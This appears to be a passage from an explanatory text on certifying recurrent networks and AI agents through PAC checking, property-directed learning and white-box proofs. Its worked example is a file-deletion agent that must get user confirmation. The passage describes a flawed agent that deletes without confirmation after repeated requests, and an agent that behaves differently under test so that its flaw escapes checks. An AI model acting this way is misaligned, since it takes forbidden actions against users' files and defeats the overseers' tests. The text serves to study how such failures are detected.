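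The alternative is to learn a machine for the whole network and then check it against the rule. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) compares the two methods on a network trained to recognise valid event sequences from a car's cruise controller, where the rule was that the driver can brake only after accelerating. Learning only the violations gave an empty machine in every run, in half a second or less on average. Learning the whole network took at least 12 seconds and often reached the 200-second time limit, and five of the seven machines it produced broke the rule. Mayr and colleagues report that the network rejected all the counterexamples from these machines. They then drew two million more sequences and found no violation by the network in those either.

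An empty result can still mislead. In another experiment, the network had learned to recognise nested brackets of two kinds with 99.6% accuracy. In the least strict setting (ε = δ = 0.005), one of five runs found a real mistake after about 90 seconds. The other four ended within a few hundredths of a second, so they must have returned an empty machine for the same faulty network.

The method also found violations that ordinary test data had missed. One network that classified computer logs as normal or abnormal never labeled an abnormal log as normal in a test set of 33,600 logs. But within seconds, Mayr and colleagues found sequences that it labeled normal even though they contained symbols known only from abnormal logs.

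Their machines can also help explain a fault. They trained a network on sequences from an online shop and deliberately included some in which a user buys from an empty cart. The machine for the rule against this showed that the violations involved requesting the product list in an open session. Learning this machine took 103 to 191 seconds on average, compared with 8 to 36 seconds for a machine of the whole network, but the first violation appeared in less than four seconds.

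If learning stops at a size limit while the test sample still contains disagreements, the guarantee is weaker. Mayr and colleagues' 2021 paper revises the formula for this case. With ε = δ = 0.01 and 530 samples, five disagreements raise the guaranteed error bound from 1% to about 6%. For some of the machines learned from the bracket network, the revision raised the average bound from 0.2% to 16%.

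### Checking the rule during learning

In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues keep L*'s model of the whole network but check each hypothesis against the rule as soon as L* produces it. If the hypothesis accepts a forbidden string, they run that string on the network. If the network accepts it too, they have found a real violation and stop. If the network rejects it, the hypothesis is wrong and the string becomes a counterexample for L*. When the hypothesis obeys the rule, they sample strings, looking for any that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If they find none, the network obeys the rule in the PAC sense.

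Researchers trained 30 LSTMs on random regular languages and ran 138 checks, each with a rule that permits the training language and some additional strings. They compared their method with plain random sampling and with learning a complete machine first.

| Method | Checks that found a violation | Average time (s) | Average length of the violation | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
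| Random sampling | 122 | 92 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Learning first, then checking | 30 | 444 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Checking during learning | 109 | 21 | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking during learning was much faster, and short violations are easier to understand. But it found no violations in at least 13 checks where random sampling did. If the average time covers all 138 checks, at most four can have reached the ten-minute limit, so at least nine of the checks that missed violations probably ended with "property satisfied". This is compatible with the guarantee, which allowed violations on up to 0.05% of sampled strings.

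A violation can also reveal many related ones. In one case, the network wrongly accepted abcee, and abce formed a loop in the learned machine. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found such repeating faults for 81 of the 109 violations.

They also tested seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, such as those that might spread a disease. A two-state hypothesis was enough to find a real mistake in each network. The complete machines had 36 to 328 states, so such a small hypothesis can hardly have described the networks well. The mistakes are still certain because the networks themselves made them.

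### Certifying the rule for the deletion agent

The rule is that every deletion needs a confirmation since the previous deletion. Suppose conversations have four messages, and each message is independently d with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. The flawed agent breaks the rule only on dddd, which occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and the repaired agent never breaks it.

Someone with access to the code can use the simulation relation to prove that the repaired agent follows the rule. No such proof is possible for the flawed agent, because every sound model of it contains the unconfirmed deletion.

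The repaired agent passes the 12 W-method tests that exposed the flawed one, so it obeys the rule if it has at most four behavioural states. But an agent that gives in after four refusals instead of three has five behavioural states and also passes all 12 tests.

For a PAC statement with ε = δ = 0.01, 530 random conversations without a violation are enough. The repaired agent always passes this test, and the flawed agent passes about 95% of the time. The statement is true of both, because the flawed agent commits a violation in one of 10,000 conversations, well below 1%. Over a million conversations, it would still make about 100 unconfirmed deletions. If dddd does occur in the sample, L* learns a machine of the violations with six states, two more than the agent, because the machine must also record whether the user has confirmed and whether a violation has occurred.

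Measured fidelity hardly distinguishes the two agents. On 1,000 recorded conversations, the designer's machine matches the repaired agent every time and has a 90% chance of matching the flawed agent every time too. If a model obeys the rule and agrees with the system on 99.9% of conversations, the system could still break the rule in all of the remaining 0.1%.

| Result | Access needed | Assumption | Conclusion about unconfirmed deletions | Typical failure |
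|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound over-approximation | Code or weights | The model includes every real transition | Repaired agent: they never happen. Flawed agent: no proof possible | Regions are too coarse and cause false alarms |
| Equivalence under a bound | Inputs and outputs, with a reliable reset | At most four behavioural states | Repaired agent: they never happen. Flawed agent: dddd reveals one | The system has more states than assumed |
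| PAC statement | Inputs and outputs | Independent tests from the users' distribution | Repaired agent: at most 1% of conversations, with 99% confidence. Flawed agent: usually the same result | Rare violations pass, or users change |
| Measured fidelity | Recorded runs | New conversations resemble the recorded ones | Both agents: probably no disagreement in 1,000 conversations | Disagreements are concentrated in unsafe cases |
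| Replayed counterexample | Inputs and outputs | The test records confirmations and deletions correctly | Flawed agent: one has happened. Repaired agent: no conclusion | People mistake the absence of a counterexample for proof |

If the agent samples its actions, one successful replay still proves that the violation can happen, but a failed replay doesn't rule it out. An agent that gives in to the fourth request 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of refusing in all of ten replays. Predicting how often it gives in requires further assumptions, such as the Markov property behind ProbGuard's bound.

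All five results also depend on a correct formal version of the rule. Dantas and colleagues call writing this formal version the bottleneck in verifying agents. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations of ordinary text into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In the deletion example, a rule that mentions only the delete tool does not cover files that the agent removes with a shell command.

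### What ends a certificate

A certificate covers one version of a system under stated conditions. When the developer updates the language model, none of the evidence from testing the old version certifies the new one. The same tests can be rerun, and repeating the deletion agent's 12 tests takes about six minutes at 30 seconds each. Old counterexamples are also worth replaying, and the old machine can serve as L*'s first hypothesis.

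A new prompt can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new model can, even though the weights stay the same. A proof about the weights still holds under the new prompt only if it covered every prompt the developer might use. A certificate can remain valid after a change of prompt or model if it is based on a rule that the agent's framework enforces, such as blocking the delete tool until the user confirms. But that certificate no longer holds if the developer adds a shell tool that can also delete files.

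A sound over-approximation stays valid when the user population changes, because it covers every input sequence. Equivalence under a bound also stays valid, provided the new users send only messages in the alphabet. PAC statements and measured fidelity depend on the population. If no conversation becomes more than r times as likely as before, the error limit grows by a factor of at most r, but r can be very large. If the share of d messages rises from 10% to 90%, dddd becomes 6,561 times as likely, and the flawed agent breaks the rule in 66% of conversations instead of 0.01%.

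Tests also mislead if the system behaves differently when someone tests it, which can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, the flawed agent might count refusals only when the folder contains customer files, while the tester uses an empty folder. The tester's input alphabet then omits the folder's contents. The agent would pass any number of tests in the empty folder, and the resulting PAC statement or bounded equivalence would hold only there. Recording the network's activations during those tests wouldn't help, because the folder would still be empty. An analysis of the code could find the flaw if it allowed for any folder contents.

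Testers can reduce this risk by using copies of real folders and making simulated tools respond like the real ones. They can't eliminate it by testing alone, because the agent may react to a difference they haven't noticed.

### Certificates with and without access to the internals

People outside the company that built a system can obtain black-box certificates for it. Mayr and colleagues stress that their method works when privacy or security prevents the owner from revealing the weights or code. It doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so a customer or regulator can run the same tests on products from different vendors and compare the results. The rule that a network is checked against can be any program, or even another network. In one experiment, two networks each passed a check against the same language, but a direct comparison showed that they were not equivalent, because one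 rejected the empty string. Black-box tests can also cover the complete product, including prompts, filters and tools that an analysis of the weights would leave out.

White-box certificates can show that something never happens, and they don't require a guess about the number of states or the distribution of users. Jacoby and colleagues' proofs cover infinitely many altered inputs at once, including ones that random tests would almost never produce. White-box analysis can also cover conditions that don't occur during testing. Anyone with the same weights can recheck the proof.

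So far, however, these proofs cover only small networks. Jacoby and colleagues leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also not account for rounding on real hardware. An outside auditor also needs evidence that the analysed weights are the ones in use.

White-box analysis and black-box testing can check different parts of the same safeguard. The code that blocks the delete tool is an ordinary program, so white-box analysis can prove that no call gets through until a variable records the user's confirmation. If a language model sets that variable from the user's message, black-box tests can estimate how often it wrongly treats "fine, whatever" as permission.
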